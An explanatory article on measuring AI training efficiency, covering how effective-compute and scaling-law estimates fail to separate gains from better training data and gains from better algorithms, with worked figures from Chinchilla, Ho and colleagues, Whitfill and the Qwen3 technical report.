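# Separating better data from better algorithms in measures of AI training efficiency

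## What efficiency estimates measure and where data enters them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most of its learning traditionally happens in pretraining, when the network reads an enormous body of text, predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts its internal numbers according to its errors. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or an agent. Pretraining takes a great deal of arithmetic, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen year after year. Researchers usually call this fall "algorithmic progress", although it includes more than better algorithms. *AI software progress*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the trend, lists improvements in data quality as one source of the fall, alongside algorithms and training techniques.

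Researchers disagree widely about how much of the saving comes from data and how much from methods. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about how to classify them. Two people can agree on everything that changed between an old model and a new one but still disagree about which changes count as data and which as methods.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. For an ordinary language model it depends on two quantities: N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D, the number of tokens the network processes during training. The standard approximation is

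C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4N, bringing the total to about 6N per token. The count ignores some smaller costs, and researchers do not all count N in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while the 2022 Chinchilla paper included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains this difference.

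DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

D is the number of tokens processed, so ten passes over a small corpus use as much compute as one pass over a corpus ten times the size. C covers only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown (2020) name this as a limitation of *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early study of efficiency in image recognition whose measurements leave out the compute used in development. C also excludes the compute used to clean a corpus or to run another model to write training text.

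### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a test text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 4, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Both depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so two losses are directly comparable only when these are the same. The other common measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks.

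Loss falls in a regular way as models and training runs grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the added loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With Chinchilla's own N and D, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is about 1.94, a perplexity of 6.9.

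The formula remains in use, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) starts from the same three terms. But D only counts tokens, and the formula has no term for the quality of the text. The effect of quality is included in the constants, which describe one corpus, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The derivation also assumes that the model sees each token only once. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on C4, a filtered web corpus, and on a collection of computer code, and found nearly the same rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. This does not mean that a token from one corpus improves a model as much as a token from another.

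### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements come in different units. One technique lowers perplexity, another raises a test score, and there is no obvious way to compare them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to convert them all into compute. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the new technique, using that compute as well as possible, and measure its performance.
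2. Train a model with the same C and the new technique, and measure its higher performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach the higher performance without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

They applied it to techniques that come after pretraining, but the definition works equally well for pretraining. If a developer reaches some loss with 10²² FLOP, and the old technique would have needed 5 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is 5.

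Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the same developer, now five times as efficient, raises training compute from 10²² to 4 × 10²² FLOP, effective compute becomes 5 × 4 × 10²², or 2 × 10²³. This is twenty times the starting point, with a factor of four from compute and a factor of five from efficiency. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They describe the section containing this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

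Usually nobody has done the larger old-style run, so the researcher has to decide what it would have looked like. Hernandez and Brown allow it more compute, more parameters, the extra data needed to avoid overfitting (memorizing the examples instead of learning from them) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Davidson and colleagues likewise assume that the extra compute goes into further training on the original kind of text, not on material chosen for the task. Because the imagined run gets as much of the old kind of text as it needs but no better text, any benefit from better text counts towards the gain, along with any benefit from better methods. The figure that people call algorithmic progress therefore includes the effect of data quality.

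A measured efficiency gain also depends on the performance measure, the family of models and the scale. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that it depends heavily on the chosen performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute than a new one, so the measured gain is modest. A hard target may be almost out of the old method's reach, which makes the measured gain enormous. They estimate that changing the target could change the pace of progress that Hernandez and Brown measured by around a factor of ten. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), adds that some gains grow with training compute, so a single multiplier measured on small models can mislead when applied to larger ones.

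Because gains multiply, researchers often convert them into shares of progress by comparing their logarithms. In the example above, the factor of four accounts for 46 percent of the twenty-fold growth on a logarithmic scale, and the factor of five accounts for 54 percent. This works when the factors act independently. When they don't, each factor's share depends on the order in which one swaps the old ingredients for the new, so Erdil and Besiroglu average over every possible order, using a technique from game theory known as Shapley values. "Half of progress" can therefore mean different things under the two methods.

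### Five changes in one comparison

A comparison between an old model and a new one usually mixes five changes.

The new model may have been trained on more tokens. Training Chinchilla on 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would have doubled its training compute and, according to the formula, lowered its loss from 1.94 to 1.91.

The model may have been trained on better tokens. Suppose DeepMind had kept to 1.4 trillion tokens but found text so much cleaner that each token improved the model as much as two of the old ones. The loss would have fallen as much as if DeepMind had doubled the number of old tokens, but training compute would not have changed. Training compute, C, depends on the number of tokens, D, but not on their quality.

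The developer may have split the compute differently between model size and data. Halving the parameter count N and doubling the number of training tokens D leaves 6ND unchanged but can change the loss. The best-known example is the Chinchilla reallocation, the shift after 2022 towards smaller models trained on more tokens.

The methods may be better. Methods include the architecture (the network's internal design), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is, and similar choices that a developer could change without changing the training text.

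Finally, the new model may have benefited from compute used on another model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. As Ho notes, researchers typically count only the compute of the model they are studying, so they leave out the other model's compute and the new model looks remarkably efficient.

These changes are commonly sorted either into compute and everything else, or into compute, methods and data.

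| Change | Is it inside C? | Two-way account | Three-way account |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens | Yes | Compute | Compute |
| Better tokens | No | Everything else | Data |
| Different split between model size and tokens | No, if 6ND stays the same | Everything else | Methods, though some count it as data |
| Better methods | No | Everything else | Methods |
| Another model's compute | No, C covers only the model under study | Everything else | Data, unless someone adds the teacher's compute |

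The three-way column follows Beren Millidge (2025), who argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress is left over after accounting for compute. Erdil and Besiroglu also divide progress into compute, data and algorithms, but by "data" they mean the number of images in the training set, so a cleaner set of the same size would not count as more data. A low share for data in their sense is therefore not evidence against a high share in Millidge's sense.

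The row for the split between model size and tokens is the least settled. Ho lists the Chinchilla reallocation among algorithmic innovations, but the essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers whose work Ho relies on there, at one point counts it as data progress, along with better text and fewer repeated passes. The rows are also not independent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind analysis, cites a finding that the best split has fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. A developer who improves the text may therefore need to change the split too, and the combined benefit doesn't clearly belong to either row.

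Statistical studies face the same difficulty from another side. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and replaced N and D in the scaling law with "effective" versions that grow with time. Their effective data is

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and β′ the rate of improvement. A token in a later year counts as more than one token of the reference year. Effective parameters work the same way, and the product of the two gives effective compute. Nothing in the equation distinguishes better text from a network that learns more from the same text, because both raise β′. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this among their limitations. It also means that a high figure for "data efficiency" in such a study is not a measurement of data quality.

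### Why the division matters

A published method can be reused on new models without being used up, but selecting better text may draw on a limited supply. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which reports an experiment with small models, notes that most of the public corpora it compares are selections from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and describes such selection as "consumption of a finite stock". If past savings came mainly from selecting the best parts of an existing archive, they may not continue at the same rate.

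Developers can also buy data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply labeled training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. Progress from purchased data depends on budgets and the supply of experts as well as on ideas. A rival can copy some of this progress by training on a model's outputs, without learning how the model's developer trained it. Ho points out that this method, called distillation, can reproduce an existing ability with less compute but does not give a frontier developer an ability beyond those of the models already trained.

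Forecasts tend not to account for these differences. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models that calculate improvements in software efficiency from research inputs, including the compute for experiments and the share of research tasks that AI can do. The models then multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. One of them, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), treats algorithmic efficiency as a result of research and development. A model of this type uses the whole historical saving as evidence of what research can achieve. If purchases of expert-written data produced part of that saving, the model attributes too much of it to research and may overestimate what automated researchers could do.

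The correction could be small, though, since finding better text is often research too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an observation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in corpora look like work that automated researchers could do by training models on different selections of text and comparing their performance. A forecast therefore needs to consider not only data's total share of progress, but also how much of that share came from testing and selecting text, which more research effort could speed up, and how much came from new material that someone had to write or pay for.

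## The view that data and methods belong in one combined figure

One response to these difficulties is to report a single figure for data and algorithms together. A developer who can match last year's model with a third of the compute saves the same amount whether the improvement came from cleaner text or a better optimizer. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the combined saving "software progress" and defines it as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, "through better algorithms or data".

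The combined figure is directly useful for some practical questions. To estimate when a small company could afford to train a model that only the largest laboratories can train today, a government needs to know how fast the compute requirement is falling from all causes together. Ho gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If software progress is fast and easy to copy, novices may soon have enough compute to train such a model themselves.

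The total is also easier to estimate. As Ho explains, an estimate requires each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability. Researchers can collect these without knowing what text the model learned from.

Another argument for a combined figure is that some innovations only help models of certain sizes. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore prefer to compare models as their designers built them. They cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design, the same compute as a network from 1989, and the Transformer performed poorly. A small experiment that isolates one ingredient may similarly undervalue it. Comparing finished models avoids this problem, but it has to measure each model's data and methods together.

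### Image recognition: fixed data, then counted data

The first estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, when trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The target was 79.1 percent accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The compute needed to reach it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Because the training images stayed the same, this figure measures only progress in methods.

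Hernandez and Brown divide the 44-fold gain into two factors. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass. They call the reduction in passes "data efficiency", which here, unlike in the language-model studies, can only mean that the network learned more from each image.

The measured gain depends somewhat on when the old network's training stops. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold.

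Erdil and Besiroglu replaced the fixed target with a statistical model. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image-recognition models and described each model's accuracy as a function of effective compute and effective data. The statistical model allowed both to grow with the calendar year as well as with physical compute and the number of training images. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

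They then used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among algorithms, compute and data, where data means only the number of images. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much later and larger network, they attributed 42 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 44 percent to compute and 15 percent to data. Across all their pairs of models, algorithms accounted for between 25 and 70 percent.

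### From 231 language models to one rate

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They searched about 200 papers for models with a published perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The first two consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third is an older collection of English text. They also evaluated 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, about 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size in tokens that the calculation needs. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with many similar models do not distort the result. It also excludes distilled models, because Ho and colleagues expected them to scale differently.

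With effective parameters and effective data growing exponentially, the scaling law becomes

L = (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The two new constants, α_year and β_year, measure how fast each term shrinks over time when N and D stay the same. The formula leaves out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the sample was too noisy to estimate it well. Of the constants, only A and B differ across the three benchmarks.

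Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this formula. They tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant predicted the omitted losses well, with an R² of about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect.

In the fitted model, effective data grows at β_year/β per year and effective parameters at α_year/α. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time is ln 2 divided by that sum. In the first preprint, β_year was 0.036 and β was 0.040, which gives 0.90 per year for data. For parameters, α_year was 0.004 and α was 0.068, which gives 0.06. The sum is 0.96 per year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The figure in the paper is 8.4 months, the median after refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the dataset. At that rate, the compute requirement falls by a factor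 of about 2.7 each year.

The abstract of the first preprint gives a 95 percent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred model. The abstract of the later version, which Ho and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gives a 90 percent interval of around 2 to 22 months, which combines the results of many differently structured models. The two intervals measure different things, so the wider range doesn't by itself show a large loss of confidence.

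| Version | Estimate | Median halving time | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint | Preferred model | 8.4 months | not given | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| First preprint | Ten best variants combined | 7.8 months | not given | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| NeurIPS | Preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| NeurIPS | Different structures combined | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

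Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset, corrected errors and changed how they combined the models so that the interval would better reflect disagreement among them. The 95 percent interval for the preferred model alone widened only a little. The combined interval is the better guide to the uncertainty, since several model structures fit the data about equally well. It is extremely wide, running from a halving time of 22.5 months, or a 1.4-fold gain each year, to one of 1.7 months, or a gain of more than 130-fold, though Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end.

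Ho and colleagues also made a simpler check. They found later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity and measured how fast the required compute fell. In the NeurIPS version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, an earlier language model, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, another earlier model, it halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times are longer than the main estimates but within the combined interval. They put less weight on this check because it uses few models and depends on the choice of earlier model.

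### The 22,000-fold gain and the shares of progress

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their rate from 2014 to 2023 and calculate that progress in pretraining improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for slightly under two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

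The figure of 22,000 is very sensitive to the halving time. Nine years contain about 14 halvings of 7.5 months each, which gives roughly 22,000. The same calculation gives about 7,400 with the first preprint's 8.4 months, and only 28 with 22.5 months, the slow end of the combined interval.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of this size either. They found no compute saving of even 10,000-fold in their dataset, partly because early researchers are unlikely to have trained their models with very large amounts of compute. They also warn that some techniques become less useful as models grow, while others help little until models are large. Their result therefore does not imply that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a much larger one.

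They also used Shapley values to break down the fall in predicted perplexity from one model to another. The table shows two of these comparisons as they appear in each version of the paper.

| Comparison | Version | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | First preprint | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
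| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | NeurIPS | 50.2% | 26.0% | omitted | 24.4% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | First preprint | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | NeurIPS | 63.1% | 29.7% | omitted | 7.4% |

The NeurIPS version omits parameter efficiency because it was almost always zero. Ho and colleagues conclude from the full set of comparisons that scaling produced 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms produced 5 to 40 percent.

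"Data scaling" in this table refers to the number of tokens in the training set, so that column belongs with compute. Better text would appear under "data efficiency", together with better methods, so the table doesn't show how much better text contributed. In the first preprint's comparison of the 2012 network with GPT-3, better text could account for anywhere from none to all of the 16.8 percent under data efficiency. On Epoch AI's website, Ho and colleagues attribute the 5 to 40 percent to "novel algorithms", which is more specific than their method allows.

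### Why the model cannot separate data from methods

A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose that, because of better text, each token in year t is worth q(t) tokens of the reference year. Suppose also that, because of better methods, a network learns a(t) times as much from any given token. Effective data is then

D_eff = D × q(t) × a(t)

and the data term of the scaling law becomes B/(D × q × a)^β. The loss depends only on the product q × a. If q were ten times larger and a ten times smaller, the formula would predict exactly the same loss for every model.

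If both factors grow exponentially, with q(t) = exp(κt) and a(t) = exp(μt), their product is exp((κ + μ)t), so the fitted rate is the sum κ + μ. The first preprint's rate of 0.90 per year is therefore equally consistent with improvement entirely from text (κ = 0.90, μ = 0), entirely from methods (κ = 0, μ = 0.90), or from any mixture of the two. A larger sample of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how it divides between κ and μ.

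To separate the two factors, a researcher needs to know one of them independently. Hernandez and Brown in effect set κ to zero by using the same images throughout. In language modeling, a researcher could train the same network with the same methods on an old corpus and a new one. This would reveal the change in q, because a would stay the same.

Ho and colleagues isolated the effect of one method, the transformer architecture behind nearly all current language models, by adding a term for it to the formula. They could do this because they knew which models in their sample were transformers. In the NeurIPS version, the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, or about 23 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They had no similar measure of the quality of each model's training text.

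They write in the first preprint that whether the data requirement fell because of better data or better algorithms is "not a question that our model equips us to answer".

The division between parameters and data in their results is also unreliable. In the first preprint, the 95 percent intervals for α_year (−0.058 to 0.032) and β_year (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero, so neither rate is statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, a high value for one rate tended to come with a low value for the other, but the sum of the two was positive in about 95 percent of the resamples. The sample therefore gives fairly good evidence that efficiency improved, but much weaker evidence about whether the gain came through parameters or data.

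There is reason not to rely on the near-zero values for parameter efficiency in the Shapley table. Erdil and Besiroglu found the opposite pattern in image recognition, where innovations that made better use of compute explained 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as those that made better use of data. Their formula pairs data with compute, while the language-model formula pairs data with parameters. A gain that counts as data efficiency in one study may therefore count as compute or parameter efficiency in the other.

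### When laboratories differ at the same date

The difficulty described so far is only in dividing the total between data and methods, so a supporter of the combined figure could accept it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the total may also be wrong.

In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, efficiency depends only on the date, so every laboratory has the same efficiency at the same time. But some laboratories have better methods or better text than others. Whitfill represents these differences with an extra term, ε, for how far a laboratory's efficiency is above or below the average for its year. If ε were unrelated to the size of the training run, it would only add noise. However, laboratories run small experiments first and can decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

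If the laboratories with better text and methods also train on more tokens, their models have low losses for both reasons. The statistical model includes the token count but not the quality of the text or methods, so it overestimates β, the effect of tokens. Growth in training sets then seems to explain more of the improvement over the years than it does, and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. If the better laboratories train on fewer tokens, the estimated rate is too high.

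Whitfill gives reasons why firms with more data might have either better or worse methods. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers. But a firm with better methods may already have the leading product with a modest dataset, and so have little reason to collect more.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses using a known rate of progress of 45 percent a year and the real token counts and dates from the dataset of Ho and colleagues. The standard method estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between a laboratory's quality and its token count was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

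Whitfill also offers a clue to the direction of the bias in the real data. Experiments that change the number of tokens while keeping the methods fixed give a β of around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. With a β of 0.37, the data-side rate would fall from 0.90 per year to about 0.10, and the halving time would lengthen from nine months to about seven years.

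Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine is probably too large. The experimental β measures how fast the loss falls towards its floor, E. The preferred model of Ho and colleagues has no floor, so its β measures the fall in the whole loss, including the part that no amount of training can remove. This makes β smaller even without any bias. For example, under the Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's training tokens lowers its total loss by about 1.5 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.02 in a formula without a floor. For a model with 100 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the same calculation gives about 0.14.

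Leaving out the floor reduces β and β_year by roughly the same proportion, so their ratio changes much less than β alone. Whitfill's calculation corrects β but keeps the original β_year.

Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing floor as an explanation for their low exponents, because a version of their model with a floor produced similar values. However, the estimated floor was close to zero, so the check was weak. They think it more likely that the models in their sample cover a range of compute in which different exponents are hard to distinguish. None of this rules out selection bias, and Whitfill's general point applies to almost any estimate based on published models. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or data in which an outside event changed the amount of compute but not the methods.

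### Whether other estimates support the total

Ho has since described Whitfill's criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". In his essay for Epoch AI, he still concludes that the compute requirement probably falls severalfold each year, because different approaches all indicate rapid progress. He compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. From this and similar comparisons among OpenAI's models, he estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10 times per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Across the pretraining studies he surveys, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times per year.

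The central estimates agree more closely than these ranges suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three of them. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold each year, or a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate an improvement of about threefold each year, or a halving time of 7½ months.

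This agreement is some evidence that the total is roughly right, but it is weaker than it looks because one figure is an informed guess, another comes from prices, and the third has an interval of 2 to 22 months.

Later work has moved away from perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a capability score for each model. It measures progress both as the fall in training compute needed to reach a given score and as the rise in scores at a given amount of compute. This method can include newer models that have no published perplexity on the old benchmarks, but the score still combines the effects of better training data and better methods.

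Other calculations also still use the combined figure as an input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses four estimates of efficiency progress, including the 8.4-month halving time from the first preprint, equal to a rate of 0.99 per year, and the nine-month figure for image recognition. The 6.1-month halving time from the preferred model in the NeurIPS version would give a rate of 1.36 instead of 0.99.

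## The view that most of the progress is data progress

The combined figure does not show how much of the saving came from better text. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that "a large fraction (but certainly not all)" of what people call algorithmic progress was data progress. He was writing mainly about the preceding three years. Millidge warns that he is arguing from experience in the field, without detailed evidence. But some of his claims are specific enough to compare with what developers have published.

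### Millidge's argument

Millidge can name only two recent changes in method that had a massive effect. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. The other is mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected, often task-like text. Both depend heavily on the right data. He considers the other changes minor, including QK-norm (an extra step that keeps the attention mechanism stable), better designs for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters on each token), and perhaps the new Muon optimizer.

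Over the same period, developers moved from training on almost uncurated web pages to training on text that closely matches the tasks they want their models to do, much of it written by other models. Millidge uses "quality" to mean this match, and adds that a cynic would call the tasks "the evals". He believes that a model with GPT-4's size and amount of training data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark if the data were like GPT-3's. Probably nobody has trained such a model, so people can easily credit scale or methods with gains that came from better data.

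Millidge's definition of quality also limits the claim. He expects that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, would beat Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or predicting spam from different years, which are skills nobody measures. Data's share of progress therefore depends on the test, and it should be larger for mathematics than for predicting ordinary web pages.

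He also sees signs that methods have recently begun to matter more. Large labs have adopted bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, and Muon is starting to replace the older optimizer AdamW.

### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Millidge's main example is that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He is largely right about the architecture of Qwen3's dense models, which use every parameter for every token. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes a transformer with three refinements: RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embeddings. The larger Llama 2 models also have grouped-query attention, which saves memory. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists the same four components for the dense models, plus QK-norm.

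| | Llama 2 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 68.9 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8 | 93.4 |

However, Qwen3-32B used about eight times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, because it was trained on 18 times as many tokens. Some of its lead comes from this extra compute rather than from better text.

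The other Llama 2 models give a rough idea of how much of Qwen3-32B's lead comes from compute. The 70-billion-parameter model used 5.4 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model on the same corpus and scored 14 points higher on MMLU. Qwen3-32B used eight times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model and scored another 15 points higher, so compute alone could explain most or all of its lead on this test. Compute cannot plausibly explain the lead in mathematics. Between the same two Llama 2 models, the average score on GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics test, rose from 28.7 to 35.2, while Qwen3-32B averages 77.5. The two developers ran GSM8K slightly differently, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

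An obvious explanation is Qwen3's training data. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models, including specialized ones for mathematics and code, to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and programs. After a general first stage, the team trained Qwen3 on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code and reasoning. The 6ND estimate of Qwen3's training compute excludes the compute that the earlier models used to write the synthetic text.

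A comparison within the Qwen family comes closer to equal compute. Qwen3 had twice as many training tokens as its predecessor, Qwen2.5, and the Qwen Team found that each dense Qwen3 model performs about as well as a Qwen2.5 model of roughly twice its size. Twice the tokens and half the parameters come to about the same compute. Qwen3-32B used about 11 percent less than Qwen2.5-72B, and the two models scored as follows:

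| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| MATH | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 58.7 | 67.1 |

The architectures are nearly identical, so much of the gain in programming and on the harder knowledge test probably comes from the new text. But the Qwen Team also chose new learning rates and batch sizes, and scores on MMLU and MATH did not improve.

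The same report contains evidence that methods matter. With the same pretraining data, Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models matched its dense models while using only a fifth as many parameters on each token, and so roughly a fifth of the training compute. That fivefold saving from mixture-of-experts as a whole is substantial, although Millidge lists finer-grained experts among the minor improvements.

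### Spending on data

Millidge also cites laboratories' spending on data. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they buy practice environments for agents, some of which copy websites such as Amazon and Airbnb in detail. He thinks this spending may be growing three- to fourfold a year, as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the figures to claim it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each appear to spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

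Such sums are good evidence that laboratories expect better data to improve their models, but much weaker evidence about data's share of past efficiency gains. Much of the money buys data for post-training, often to teach skills that earlier models lacked altogether. Some of the largest improvements in pretraining text cost their users almost nothing, because anyone can download a well-filtered public corpus. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests comparing what laboratories spend on data with what they spend on compute and researchers, but leaves this for future research.

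### Objections to the essay

A member of the forum LessWrong posted a link to Millidge's essay and cited *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, as support. One of the readers who objected replied that the paper attributes progress to methods, especially those whose advantage grows with compute, and thought its experiments were too small to show the full benefit. A transformer with 3 million parameters had gained a little over threefold from modern methods, while the nanoGPT project had gained more than tenfold from much the same methods with 124 million parameters. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes that project as a race to reach a fixed loss on one corpus in the shortest time. Better text therefore cannot explain the tenfold gain, although some of it may come from software that runs faster on the same chips.

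Another reader tried to work out data's share by elimination. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues trace a 6,930-fold gain to particular methods. Dividing the two leaves a factor of about 3.2 over eleven years for everything else, including data. The reader doubted this result because both figures are based on prediction loss, and better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves loss.

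Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, replied that it does not attribute the remaining factor to data or try to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly. He thinks many specific changes have produced many specific abilities, and that it is hard to measure them all in a single unit. The member who had posted the link corrected the post and later wrote that the title claimed too much.

Others agreed that most of the progress is data progress but did not accept Millidge's conclusion. He thinks models that need so many expert-written examples still lack some core ability to learn, and he now expects human-level AI somewhat later. One reader answered that data progress "still counts", because companies could keep finding missing skills and building data for them, and might automate most jobs within a decade that way.

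### Why Ho changed his mind

Ho, first author on the main combined estimate for language models, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that most software progress "might actually be due to data quality improvements". He called Millidge's essay the best argument he knew for this position.

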